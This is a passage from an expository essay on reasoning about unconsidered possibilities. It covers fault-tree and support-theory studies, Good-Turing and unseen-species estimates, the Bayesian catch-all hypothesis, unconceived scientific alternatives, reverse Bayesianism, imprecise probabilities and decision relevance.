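| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
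| What "other" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

On the first short tree, "other" covered everything it had covered before, plus the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Its probability should have risen to 46.8% but reached only 14%. Most of the missing probability went to the three causes still listed by name. Mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did only a little better, giving "other" 21.5% when the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. There were only 29 mechanics in the two groups, but the gap is large. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch more important when the tree showed it as two separate branches.

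Slovic and colleagues explain the results by availability, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine it. More charitable explanations are that people may have reasonably trusted the person who drew the tree to include the main causes, or may have been unsure which faults belonged under which branch. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these explanations by varying how credible the cover story was and, separately, looking at which causes people came up with.

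### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of such effects. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, s, which represents how strong the evidence for it seems. When people compare a hypothesis A with its alternative B, the probability they give A is

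P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Unpacking a description means listing specific possibilities it covers, which generally increases its support, according to the theory. For example, suppose a theft has three suspects, each with a support of 2. The support for "one of the other two" might be only 3, because the phrase does not bring either person clearly to mind. Someone who considers a single suspect will give a probability of 2/5, or 40%, so three people who each consider a different suspect will give probabilities that add up to 120%. If the question names the other two, their combined support rises to 4 and the first suspect's probability drops to a third. With only two suspects, the formula makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

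Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found both patterns. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians and asked each to judge just one of four outcomes. Their average estimates were 14% that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave but die within a year, 55% that he would live between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live more than ten years, for a total of 164%. Medical students each judged either his chance of surviving the hospital stay or his chance of dying during it, and their averages were 78% and 21%, for a total of 99%. If people simply overrated whatever possibility a question asked about, this second total should also have been well over 100%.

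In another experiment, similar to the fault-tree research, doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. One group judged the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. A second group saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. These doctors gave a total of 69% to everything that "none of the above" had covered for the first group, and they gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with the first group's 31%.

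Studies in other settings have found similar results. In *Auditor Probability Judgments*, experienced auditors more than doubled the likelihood they gave a hypothesis when it was split into four equivalent ones. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, the probabilities people gave added up to more than 100% in all three cases with several possible diagnoses, whether they answered in words or numbers.

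These totals may have a simpler explanation. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes them to random errors in recall, and *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* attributes them to the way people estimate probabilities from a few imagined cases. Suppose someone imagines eight cases and hedges by adding one in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. An event with probability P then gets an average estimate of (8P + 1)/10. The estimates for two exhaustive outcomes add up to 100%, but those for four add up to 120%, because each estimate includes an extra tenth.

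This matches the general pattern, but in its simplest form does not fit the heart attack figures. For four estimates to total 164%, the constant part of each would have to be 32%, yet the average estimate for dying in hospital was 14%. It also does not explain why students who saw a short fault tree gave "other" 14% instead of 46.8%, since such hedging would barely change a probability so close to 50%.

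Support theory's predictions sometimes fail. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that unpacking an event into typical examples didn't change its judged probability, and that unpacking it into atypical examples lowered it. Perhaps odd examples lead people to picture the whole category as odd. Unpacking also had only a small effect on Hill's 32 search planners, who considered a hunter lost in the woods. Planners who went through five ways he could have left the search area raised their estimate that he was outside it from 19% to 22%, while those who went through the segments of the area lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. Only 11 of the 32 planners assigned more probability to the hypothesis they had unpacked.

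So naming a possibility does not always make it seem more likely, but leaving one out can make a big difference. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities that are about equally specific. For the police, that means comparing Mortimer with other individual residents rather than with "somebody else". One of Yudkowsky's readers mentions a man who makes the opposite mistake by putting his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty, because either he wins or he doesn't.

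### Guesses worth checking

Yudkowsky says that people need evidence for a specific idea before they raise it with anyone. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude a lot of research, because people often find the evidence for a hypothesis only after they have thought of it and gone looking. People also use reasoning as well as evidence to find hypotheses. Einstein had much the same observations as other physicists, and he reached general relativity through years of mathematical and physical reasoning. An ideal Bayesian starts with a complete list of hypotheses, so it never has to search for new ones.

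Both raising a remote possibility and ignoring it can do harm. Slovic and colleagues describe how biologists drew public attention to hypothetical dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At first people praised them for their responsibility. Then the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, people forgot in much of the debate that the dangers were hypothetical, and the public turned on the scientists. But Slovic and colleagues also point out that the pesticide DDT was in widespread use before scientists had considered its possible side effects.

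A better rule is to compare the cost of investigating a hypothesis with the expected gain. If a test costs £5 and a success would be worth £10,000, the test is worth running whenever the probability of success is above one in 2,000, so even a very unlikely hypothesis can deserve a test. This calculation becomes much more troubling when somebody claims that the stakes are vast.

The time a check takes also affects which possibility to check first. Suppose a fault has one of several possible causes. Two of them have probabilities p and q and take times a and b to check. If each check is reliable and the search stops once the cause is found, checking the first cause before the second takes an average of a + (1 − p)b, while the reverse order takes b + (1 − q)a. The first order is quicker if p/a is greater than q/b. For example, an empty tank may explain only 2% of a car's failures to start, but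 the driver can read the fuel gauge in five seconds. A weak battery may explain 40% but take five minutes to test. The driver should look at the gauge first, even though the battery is twenty times as likely to be the cause.

The case for investigating Mortimer is much weaker. Interviewing him would take perhaps an hour and have a one in a million chance of finding the killer. It would also burden him, and Yudkowsky thinks the police violate his rights even by spending time on the idea that he did it without a reason to suspect him. If the killer had left some blood, however, the police could compare it with every profile in a DNA database at once, without singling anyone out.

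Another of Yudkowsky's readers observes that when people test many guesses with little effort, most of those that pass may still be wrong. Suppose a chemist screens a thousand compounds, only one of which kills a parasite. The test never misses that one but wrongly passes 5% of the others, so about fifty useless compounds pass too. Each compound that passes has about a 2% chance of working, which is enough to justify another test but not to give the compound to patients. If the errors are independent, a second test leaves two or three useless compounds, and a third will usually eliminate them.

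## How much weight is due to what nobody has seen or thought of?

The students who saw a short fault tree gave "all other problems" too little weight. The researchers could measure the shortfall because they had removed the missing branches themselves. Outside an experiment, nobody has the full tree for comparison. When people know what kind of thing is missing, such as a butterfly species that no collector has caught, the specimens they already have support a fairly good estimate. They have much less evidence when the missing item is a theory that nobody has formulated.

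### The next new species

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species only once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. He then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find if he returned for another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), who tell this story in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, remark that the question seems impossible to answer because it is about the species Corbet had caught zero times, a column missing from his table of counts.

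A simpler question is how likely the next specimen is to belong to a new species. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of specimens seen. For example, only b and s occur once among the seven letters of "bananas". If those letters had been drawn from an unknown alphabet, the estimated probability that the next letter is new would be 2/7, or about 29%.

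This works because, if the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source, any of them could just as well have come last. An observation would have been new if it had come last only when its kind occurs once in the sample, which is true of two letters in seven. The share of such observations is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new.

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) applied a method for estimating unseen butterfly species to Shakespeare's vocabulary. His known works contain 884,647 words. They include 31,534 different words, counting "girl" and "girls" separately, and 14,376 of these occur only once. Dividing 14,376 by 884,647 gives 1.6%, so about one word in 62 on a newly discovered page of Shakespeare should be absent from the known works.

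With a large sample, the estimate is usually close in absolute terms, but its error can still be large relative to the true probability. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that after n observations its average squared error is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the source. With 10,000 observations, the typical error is therefore below 0.8 percentage points. But if the source produces one rare kind once in a million draws, a sample of 10,000 will miss it 99% of the time, and the counts will then look just as they would if it did not exist. If every other kind has turned up at least twice, the estimate is zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no method can keep the relative error small for every possible source. A butterfly collector can ignore the difference between zero and one in a million, but it may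 matter to someone estimating the risk of a new kind of disaster.

### Looking further ahead

Good and George Toulmin answered Corbet's harder question in 1956. Let Φ₁ be the number of species caught once, Φ₂ the number caught twice, and so on, and let the return trip be t times as long as the first. The expected number of new species is then about

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

For Corbet, t was one, and 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on comes to 75.

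The alternating signs come from a short calculation. Suppose a species turns up λ times on average in a trip as long as the first one. The chance of missing it on the first trip is exp(−λ), and the chance of catching it on the return trip is 1 − exp(−λt). Writing the second expression as a power series and multiplying gives

exp(−λ) × [λt − (λt)²/2! + (λt)³/3! − …].

The chance of catching the species exactly k times on the first trip is exp(−λ)λᵏ/k!, so each term in the series is one of these chances multiplied by a power of t. Adding the chances for a given k over all species gives the expected number of species caught exactly k times. The collector can replace these expected counts with the actual counts, without knowing how common any species is.

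Efron and Thisted calculated that a second body of work as large as Shakespeare's first would contain 11,430 words not found in the first, with a standard error of 178. A method of Fisher's, which assumes a particular mathematical form for word frequencies, gave 11,483. The prediction remains unchecked because nobody has found another 884,647 words of Shakespeare. Thisted and Efron later examined "Shall I die?", a poem of 429 words. According to *On the use of Thisted & Efron’s technique to determine authorship*, an unpublished draft by Sams and Matthews, the counts predict about seven new words and the poem has nine, but Matthews later said the draft contained major errors. The comparison tests very little, since scholars dispute whether Shakespeare wrote the poem.

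Orlitsky and his co-authors ran better tests on collections where the answer was known. *Hamlet* has 31,999 words, of which 4,804 are distinct. Their method accurately estimated the number of distinct words from a random fifth of the text, and it did about as well using the opening of the play. They had similar success with bacteria on human skin and with American surnames.

The original formula fails when t is much above one, so a modified method is needed. For ten times Shakespeare's output, the formula begins 143,760 − 434,300 + 2,292,000 − 14,630,000, and later terms swing even more widely. Stopping early helps, but the result depends on where one stops. Efron and Thisted used a smoothed version of the series and got about 45,000 new words from nine terms, with a standard error of 4,000. With nineteen terms they got about 54,000, with a standard error of 700,000. Orlitsky and colleagues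 average over many random stopping points, so that errors in opposite directions largely cancel.

They also proved that no method can guarantee good predictions for return trips much longer than theirs can handle. The longest trip for which a guarantee is possible grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations, so a collector with 1,000 specimens would need a million to double it. The guarantee has to hold for the worst possible source, and a particular source may be easier to predict.

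We cannot determine the size of Shakespeare's full vocabulary from his known works, however clever our method. Efron and Thisted estimate that he knew at least 35,000 words he never used, but they could set no upper limit. He might have known a million more, each so rare that he would use it on average once in a million times as much writing as we have. We would then expect to find only one of them in his known works.

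Going further requires an assumption about the source. Like earlier statisticians, Eriksson (2026) assumes in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* that the frequencies of rare kinds follow a power law. If S is the number of kinds seen so far and α is the share of them seen only once, the predicted number of new kinds is S × [(1 + t)^α − 1]. Shakespeare's α is 14,376/31,534, or 0.456. The formula predicts about 11,700 new words in an equal volume of new work (t = 1), close to the other estimates, and about 62,600 in ten times the volume (t = 10). The prediction grows without limit as t increases, although any writer's vocabulary is finite. Efron and Thisted had the same problem with Fisher's curve, which fitted the counts extremely well even though they knew it must eventually fail.

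All these methods also assume that the future sample will resemble the past one. Efron and Thisted would not expect their figures to hold if the new works were business letters. The methods also need the observations to be independent. Eriksson imagines animals that all live in a single cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. The cave could hold any number of species, so no count of earlier catches can predict how many an expedition will discover.

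### Betting on something nameless

A Bayesian needs a prior for kinds of things not yet observed, and it is hard to see where that prior could come from. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, distinguishes an event that somebody has considered and given probability zero from one they have never thought of. A traveller who comes across a giant panda may find it quite plausible afterwards, even though they had no earlier opinion about pandas to update.

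The traveller could still have had an opinion about whether the next animal would be new. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, builds a theory of belief on this observation. People can bet that the third object they see will be the same kind as the first, or that the fourth will be unlike all the others, even if they cannot name any of the objects beforehand.

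The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for such bets in 1838. Zabell explains it with an urn that at first holds only a black ball of weight θ. Whenever someone draws the black ball, they put it back along with a ball of an entirely new colour. Whenever they draw a coloured ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. Each added ball has weight one, so after n draws the total weight is θ + n, and the probability of a new colour is

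θ / (θ + n).

With θ = 1, which corresponds to De Morgan's rule, the probability that a draw is new is 1/2 for the second draw and 1/100 for the hundredth. De Morgan's rule does not require a complete list of outcomes in advance, unlike Laplace's rule of succession, which gave a probability of 11/12 for another 1 after ten 1s.

Under De Morgan's rule, the order of the draws doesn't affect the probability of a pattern. When three draws produce two of one kind and one of another, the odd one out can come first, second or third, and with θ = 1 each of these patterns has a prior probability of 1/6. Requiring that order not matter is reasonable for someone who has no reason to think the source is changing.

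But the rule's estimate does not depend on how varied the sample is. The next table compares it with Good and Turing's estimate for three samples of 100 observations. The last column uses a more general rule, which Schipper also discusses. This rule has a second parameter, α, between zero and one, and gives a new kind the probability (αk + θ)/(n + θ), where k is the number of kinds seen so far.

| Sample of 100 | Good and Turing | θ = 1 | θ = 1, α = ½ |
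|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds, each seen once | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 20 kinds, eight seen once | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| One kind, seen 100 times | 0 | 0.01 | 0.015 |

Someone who has seen a hundred different kinds in a hundred draws should clearly put the chance of a new kind on the next draw above 1%. A Bayesian can make the estimate depend on the variety in the sample by using the second parameter, or by starting out unsure about θ and learning it from the sample. Good and Turing's estimate responds to variety without any prior, but at the extremes it gives a new kind a probability of 0 or 1, which no finite sample justifies.

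### A theory that nobody has formulated

The catch-all is the hypothesis that every hypothesis stated so far is false. We can't use the butterfly methods to decide how much weight to give it. Those methods use many past draws from a source to estimate how often it will produce something new. Scientists want to know whether the true theory is already on their list, and they have no comparable sample from which to estimate that.

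Updating causes a further problem. Suppose a scientist gives theory A a prior of 0.6, theory B a prior of 0.3 and the catch-all 0.1. An experiment then has a result to which A gives a probability of 0.01 and B a probability of 0.001. Bayes' theorem also requires the probability of the result under the catch-all. This is an average over all the unformulated theories, weighted by how probable each would be if the catch-all were true:

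P(E | catch-all) = Σ P(E | T) × P(T | catch-all),

where T runs over those theories. Since nobody has formulated them, nobody knows what they predict or how to weight them. The result may be just as surprising on most of them as it is on A, or a theory that someone will think of next year may make it certain.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior if the catch-all's likelihood is 0.01 | Posterior if it is 1 |
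|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Theory B | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Catch-all | 0.1 | unknown | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The unknown likelihood cancels out when the scientist compares A with B, so they can say that A is now twenty times as probable as B, but not whether A is probably true.

Leaving out the catch-all makes the probabilities definite but can make them badly wrong. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one. If she considers only these two hypotheses and starts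 with equal priors, she should be more than 99.9999% sure the kitchen is careless.

Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she gives this hypothesis the same prior as the others, it ends up 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even if she had thought only one batch of strips in a thousand was contaminated, she should now put the probability of contamination at about 86%.

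The inspector had a clue that she might be missing a hypothesis, since both of hers made the results very unlikely. A low likelihood isn't enough by itself, because any detailed record is improbable, even a particular sequence of a hundred tosses of a fair coin. But five negative tests had a probability of 95% for a careful kitchen and 33% for a careless one, so she could easily have got results that fitted her hypotheses much better. That is a good reason to look for another hypothesis, though she can't work out from it how probable the catch-all is.

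### The record of unconceived alternatives

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem raised this worry in 1906. If two theorems of geometry contradict each other, he wrote, one must be false and the other true. Two competing hypotheses in physics can both be false, because there may be a third. He asked whether light had to be either particles or waves, or could be something else entirely.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this worry into an argument from history in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often support a fundamental theory by eliminating its rivals, which is reliable only if the true theory is among the candidates. Stanford argues that it repeatedly was not. Earlier scientists accepted the best theory they could think of, although their evidence supported other theories about as well. Nobody had yet thought of those other theories, some of which later scientists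 came to accept. Stanford sees no good reason to believe that today's scientists are much better at thinking of all the serious candidates.

One of Stanford's cases is heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this theory, the parent's body produces the material that shapes the child's. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might instead resemble each other because both developed from the same line of inherited material. August Weismann developed a theory of that kind in the 1880s.

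If Stanford is right, scientists should give the catch-all a high prior in fields like these. Suppose that prior were 0.9 in the table, with A still twice as probable as B. Even with a likelihood of 0.01, the catch-all would have a posterior of about 0.93.

Scientific realists, who think we have good reason to believe our best theories, have several replies. One is that counting discarded theories exaggerates the risk that current ones are false. Suppose nine fields find the right theory at once and keep it, while a tenth discards 21 theories before finding the right one. Then 21 of the 31 theories accepted in these fields were false, yet at any given time at least nine of the ten fields had the right theory. The philosopher Marc Lange calls it the turnover fallacy to infer from such a count that current theories are probably false. This is a serious objection to simple counts, but a less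 serious one to Stanford, who argues from how badly scientists have searched for alternatives rather than from the proportion of theories that failed.

Realists also say that the search has improved, since far more scientists now work on each problem, with better instruments and mathematics. Stanford replies that the way modern science distributes money and prestige may discourage unusual ideas. The dispute matters because we learn more from a failed search if it had a good chance of succeeding. Suppose there is an even chance that a serious rival to a theory exists. If scientists would have had a 60% chance of finding such a rival, their failure lowers its probability to about 29%. If they would have had only a 5% chance, the probability falls only to about 49%. The philosophers Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger have shown more generally how a failure to find alternatives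 can support a theory. Stanford's cases suggest that for fundamental theories the chance of finding a rival has often been low.

A third realist reply is that an unconceived theory need not overturn everything. Newton's laws still predict the motion of most planets very accurately, although general relativity has replaced them as the fundamental account of gravity. Some realists therefore believe only those parts of a theory that were responsible for its success. Stanford objects that scientists have usually been able to identify those parts only in hindsight. This seems true of Darwin's particles, which he considered essential. But it would be odd to doubt that blood circulates because someone may find a better theory of matter. Many claims about the world can remain well supported even if the catch-all has a high probability, because most of the theories in it would agree on those claims.

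### Making room for new theories

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that Bayesians keep a catch-all on their list of hypotheses as a sign of open-mindedness, but advised against giving it a numerical weight. Others have treated it as a reserve with a definite size. The reasoner takes each new theory's prior from the reserve and leaves the other weights alone. John Earman called this kind of catch-all a "well for initial probabilities for as yet unborn theories".

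Earman also saw that the reserve shrinks with each new theory. If it starts at 0.1 and each theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 0.05 and the tenth gets less than 0.0001, only because people thought of it later. He also doubted that anyone could describe a scientific revolution as taking a little probability from a reserve, since a radically new theory may change how people see all the old ones. A reasoner could add to the reserve after a surprise, but couldn't use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much to add without the missing likelihood.

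Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that when people become aware of new possibilities, they should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones, just as Bayesian updating keeps the ratios between those that remain after others are ruled out. Someone who gave two hypotheses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and who now gives a newly discovered third hypothesis 0.1, should lower the first two to 0.54 and 0.36.

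Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much weight a new possibility gets. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) gives the example of someone drawing from an urn who assigns a probability of 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to some new colour. After discovering green, they could divide the last quarter into 1/16 for green and 3/16 for other new colours, or just as well into 3/16 for green and 1/16 for the others. For repeated draws, De Morgan's rule sets this weight and also obeys reverse Bayesianism. If someone has seen one kind six times and another three times, the first remains twice as probable as the second however many new kinds turn up.

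It is less clear which ratios to keep when the possibilities are theories or other one-offs. The philosopher Anna Mahtani imagines a guest in a flat who hears someone singing in the shower. As far as the guest knows, only the landlord and a tenant called Bob live there, and each is equally likely to be the singer. The guest then realises there might be a second tenant. Until then, the landlord was as likely to be singing as Bob, and also as likely as "a tenant", since Bob was the only tenant the guest had considered. If the guest keeps both ratios, Bob must still be as likely to be the singer as "a tenant", so the probability that the second tenant is singing must be zero.

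A defender can say that the guest should keep only the ratio between the two named people, because becoming aware of a second tenant changed what "a tenant" covers. That handles this case, but Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object more generally that a new possibility can be relevant to the old ones. For example, a detective may think a slim suspect and a large one equally likely to have committed a burglary, and then realise that the thief could have climbed through a very small window. This should make the slim suspect more probable, even though the detective has observed nothing new.

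Schipper raises a different problem, which affects people who are unsure of their own prior. Suppose someone is 90% confident in one prior and 10% confident in another, and always acts on the one they trust most. They then become aware of a new possibility. The first prior can be extended to include it in ten equally plausible ways, so each extension gets 9% of their confidence. The second can be extended in only one way, which keeps the full 10%. They will switch to the second prior and may appear to have violated reverse Bayesianism, although they applied it to each prior separately. The problem seems to come more from acting on a single prior than from reverse Bayesianism, since someone who averaged the priors, weighted by confidence, would have no reason to switch.

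Supporters have also relaxed the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some possibilities that the person had taken seriously. This is more realistic, but it makes the rule less informative about what people should believe afterward.

### Open minds and old evidence

Wenmackers and Romeijn return to Shimony's advice and leave the catch-all without a number. In what they call the vocal version of their theory, the catch-all has a prior τ and a likelihood x, both unknown. For the scientist with theories A and B, the posterior of A is

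0.00667(1 − τ) / [0.007(1 − τ) + τx].

Nobody can calculate this, but A is still twenty times as probable as B. In the silent version, the scientist drops the symbols and supposes that one of the named theories is true. On that supposition, A has a probability of 20/21, or about 0.95.

Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the silent version for everyday work and the vocal one when somebody formulates a new theory. The reasoner then takes the theory out of the catch-all, decides what prior it would have deserved at the start, and updates it on all the evidence so far. The inspector can therefore count her five positive tests in favour of contaminated strips, even though she thought of contamination only after seeing the results. Because the catch-all has no definite probability, new theories cannot exhaust it in the way Earman feared.

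The drawback is that the theory gives degrees of confidence only under a supposition, as Wenmackers and Romeijn openly accept. Such conditional confidence may be enough for comparing theories, but an engineer deciding whether a bridge is safe needs to know more than which of two theories is better.

Counting old evidence in favour of new theories is also risky, because after any twenty tosses of a coin, someone can propose a hypothesis that predicts exactly those results. The results have a probability of one under this hypothesis, but less than one in a million if the coin is fair. Unless the new hypothesis has a tiny prior, it becomes more probable than the hypothesis that the coin is fair. It will probably fail within a few more tosses, but by then someone can have proposed another. Ordinary Bayesians are guaranteed that their predictions will eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis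 if it is on their list. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's reasoner can lose this guarantee because of cases like the coin.

The paper repairs the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. It treats each one as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the reasoner did, so a new hypothesis can gain further weight only from new observations. This keeps the endless supply of hypotheses tailored to the data from undermining the guarantee, but it also prevents the inspector from counting her five tests against the strips. She would have to test some fresh strips in clean water, which is easy and sensible anyway. The rule would be much harder on a historian or a geologist, who often has to judge a new theory by evidence that is already in.

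### Ranges instead of numbers

Another response is to represent the scientist's belief by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Supporters of imprecise probabilities think that people who state a precise number claim more knowledge than they have, as with the urn of ten balls in unknown proportions. If the catch-all has a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood anywhere from zero to one, its posterior in the table can be anything from zero to 0.94.

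The range reflects the scientist's ignorance, but more evidence may not narrow it. Suppose the only named hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the catch-all again has a prior of 0.1. If the coin is fair, any particular sequence of a hundred tosses has a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰, even one that looks ordinary. Some unformulated hypothesis would have made the observed sequence certain, so if the set allows every likelihood, the catch-all's posterior probability can be anywhere from zero to almost one. The tosses have only made the reasoner less sure how much probability to reserve for the catch-all.

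Excluding extreme likelihoods from the set avoids this. For example, if the scientist assumes that the catch-all makes the result in the table at most five times as probable as theory A does, the catch-all's posterior can't exceed about 0.44. But this assumption is a substantial claim about theories nobody has formulated, and it is hard to see what could justify it except experience with similar surprises in the same field.

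Adam Elga has objected that people with imprecise probabilities can turn down a guaranteed profit. Someone offers the scientist two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the catch-all is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the catch-all is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the scientist's probability for the catch-all is the whole range from zero to 0.94, each bet is favorable at one end of the range and unfavorable at the other, so many rules for imprecise reasoners allow the scientist to refuse both.

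A defender can require the scientist to plan for the two bets together, which would rule out refusing both. This doesn't help if only the first bet is available. That bet is worth taking if the catch-all's probability is below 0.6 and worth refusing if it is higher, and the scientist's range includes values on both sides of 0.6.

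## Do only possibilities that bear on a decision deserve weight?

The scientist needs a probability for the catch-all because the bet's payoff depends on whether the catch-all is true. Suppose instead that one ticket pays $1 if theory A is true, another pays $10 if theory B is true, and neither pays anything if both theories are false. A is twenty times as probable as B, so the first ticket is worth twice as much as the second. The scientist can choose between them without deciding how much weight to give theories that nobody has formulated.

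Some people conclude from cases like this that a possibility deserves weight only if it affects what somebody should do. If they are right, a reasoner can discard many of the hypotheses that fit the data, such as those that differ only about events too remote to affect anyone.

### The terms that cancel

Standard decision theory supports part of this view. Let u(a, h) be the utility of option a if hypothesis h is true, which is a number for how good the result would be. The expected utility of a is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses. The difference between two options is therefore

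EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ P(h) × [u(a, h) − u(b, h)],

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. If a and b are equally good under some hypothesis, its bracket is zero and it adds nothing to the sum, however probable it is. A possibility is decision-relevant if the options now open differ in value under it.

For example, a traveller is deciding whether to pack an umbrella for a day trip. The probability is 0.2 that it will rain at the destination, 0.3 that it will stay dry, and 0.5 that a strike will stop the trains. If there is a strike, the traveller will be stuck at home and their choice will make no difference. Packing the umbrella is worth 10 units if it rains and −2 units if it stays dry, because it is a nuisance to carry.

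| Hypothesis | Advantage of umbrella | Probability | Product | Probability without the strike | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Dry | −2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Strike | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | dropped | dropped |
| Total | | | 1.4 | | 2.8 |

Dropping the strike doubles the other two probabilities and so doubles the umbrella's advantage. The traveller should therefore pack the umbrella either way.

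As long as the options stay the same, the traveller can keep ignoring the strike, however much new evidence arrives. If a forecast is twice as likely when rain is coming as when it isn't, it raises the odds of rain against dry weather from 2:3 to 4:3, whether or not the strike is on the list.

Then the railway offers ticket insurance that costs £4 and refunds the £10 fare if there is a strike. At a strike probability of 0.5, the refund is worth £5 on average, so the traveller should buy the insurance. But a traveller who has dropped the strike and doubled the other probabilities now gives it a probability of zero, so they will think the insurance is a certain loss of £4. They should also be willing to sell the same insurance to other passengers for a penny each. Reports of a failed pay deal can't change their mind, because updating never raises a probability of zero.

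A defender can say that the traveller only set the strike aside while packing and should bring back the 0.5 when deciding on insurance. That is sensible, but then the strike had a weight of 0.5 all along, and the traveller was just not thinking about it.

### Why relevance cannot replace weights

A bolder defender could say that the strike had no probability until the railway offered the insurance. But such an offer is usually poor evidence about whether a strike will happen, so the traveller would have to estimate the probability from other evidence, such as news of the pay talks and how often earlier talks failed. That evidence supported the same probability before the offer, and would still support it if the railway withdrew the offer.

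The traveller may also need a probability to decide whether to find out more. Suppose that, before deciding on the insurance, they can phone the union and learn for certain whether there will be a strike. Without the call, they buy the insurance and gain £1 on average. With the call, they buy it only if there will be a strike, which gives an even chance of gaining £6, or £3 on average. The call is worth up to £2. If the probability of a strike were 0.9, the call would be worth only 40p, because it would be unlikely to change the traveller's decision.

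The traveller can know which hypotheses are relevant without knowing how to weigh them against one another. Rain and dry weather both matter to the umbrella decision, but the umbrella is worth packing only if rain is more than a fifth as probable as dry weather. In a desert, both hypotheses would still be relevant, but rain would be so unlikely that the traveller should leave the umbrella at home.

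Limiting the list to relevant hypotheses also leaves infinitely many. In *Knowledge, Bets and Interests*, Weatherson (2012) imagines a professor teaching decision theory with two bets. The second bet loses less than the first if things go badly and wins more if they go well, so it seems clearly better. A student called Dom wants to add a third possibility, in which a vengeful God is about to end the world and will send everyone who chose the first bet to heaven and everyone who chose the second to hell.

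Dom's possibility does bear on a decision. But people can invent a similar one for any act, such as a god who rewards carrying an umbrella, or one who rewards carrying exactly three. For each such god, they can invent another who punishes the same act, and the two cancel if their weights and stakes are equal. Assuming equal weights, however, is another use of the principle of indifference. Without some such assumption, a relevance test removes harmless hypotheses and keeps the strange ones, even before we consider how large the imagined rewards could be.

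### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage had a more modest reason for leaving possibilities out. His 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* is the best-known defence of maximising expected utility. He summed up his approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposing approach with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", as quoted in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

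Savage thought it would be ridiculous to take "look before you leap" to its extreme by choosing a single plan for the rest of one's life based on everything that could happen. Nobody can plan even a picnic that way. He therefore applied his theory to "small worlds", which the economist Ken Binmore defines in *Making decisions in large worlds* as those where you can always look before you leap.

This is good practical advice, but it doesn't support giving the omitted possibilities a probability of zero. In Savage's scheme, each state of a small world stands for a group of states in a larger one. "Rain" covers both rain with an election abroad and rain without one. The traveller leaves out the election by combining the two cases, which keeps their total probability. Dropping the strike and doubling the other probabilities, by contrast, discards the probability assigned to the strike.

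Savage's theory also makes it hard to tie probability to the decisions a person actually faces. He derived probabilities from preferences over every possible way of attaching outcomes to states, including bets nobody will ever offer. An event can therefore have a probability even if nobody has to make a choice that depends on it. A traveller who would rather win a prize if there is a strike than if a fair coin lands heads gives the strike a probability above 1/2, even if no such prize exists.

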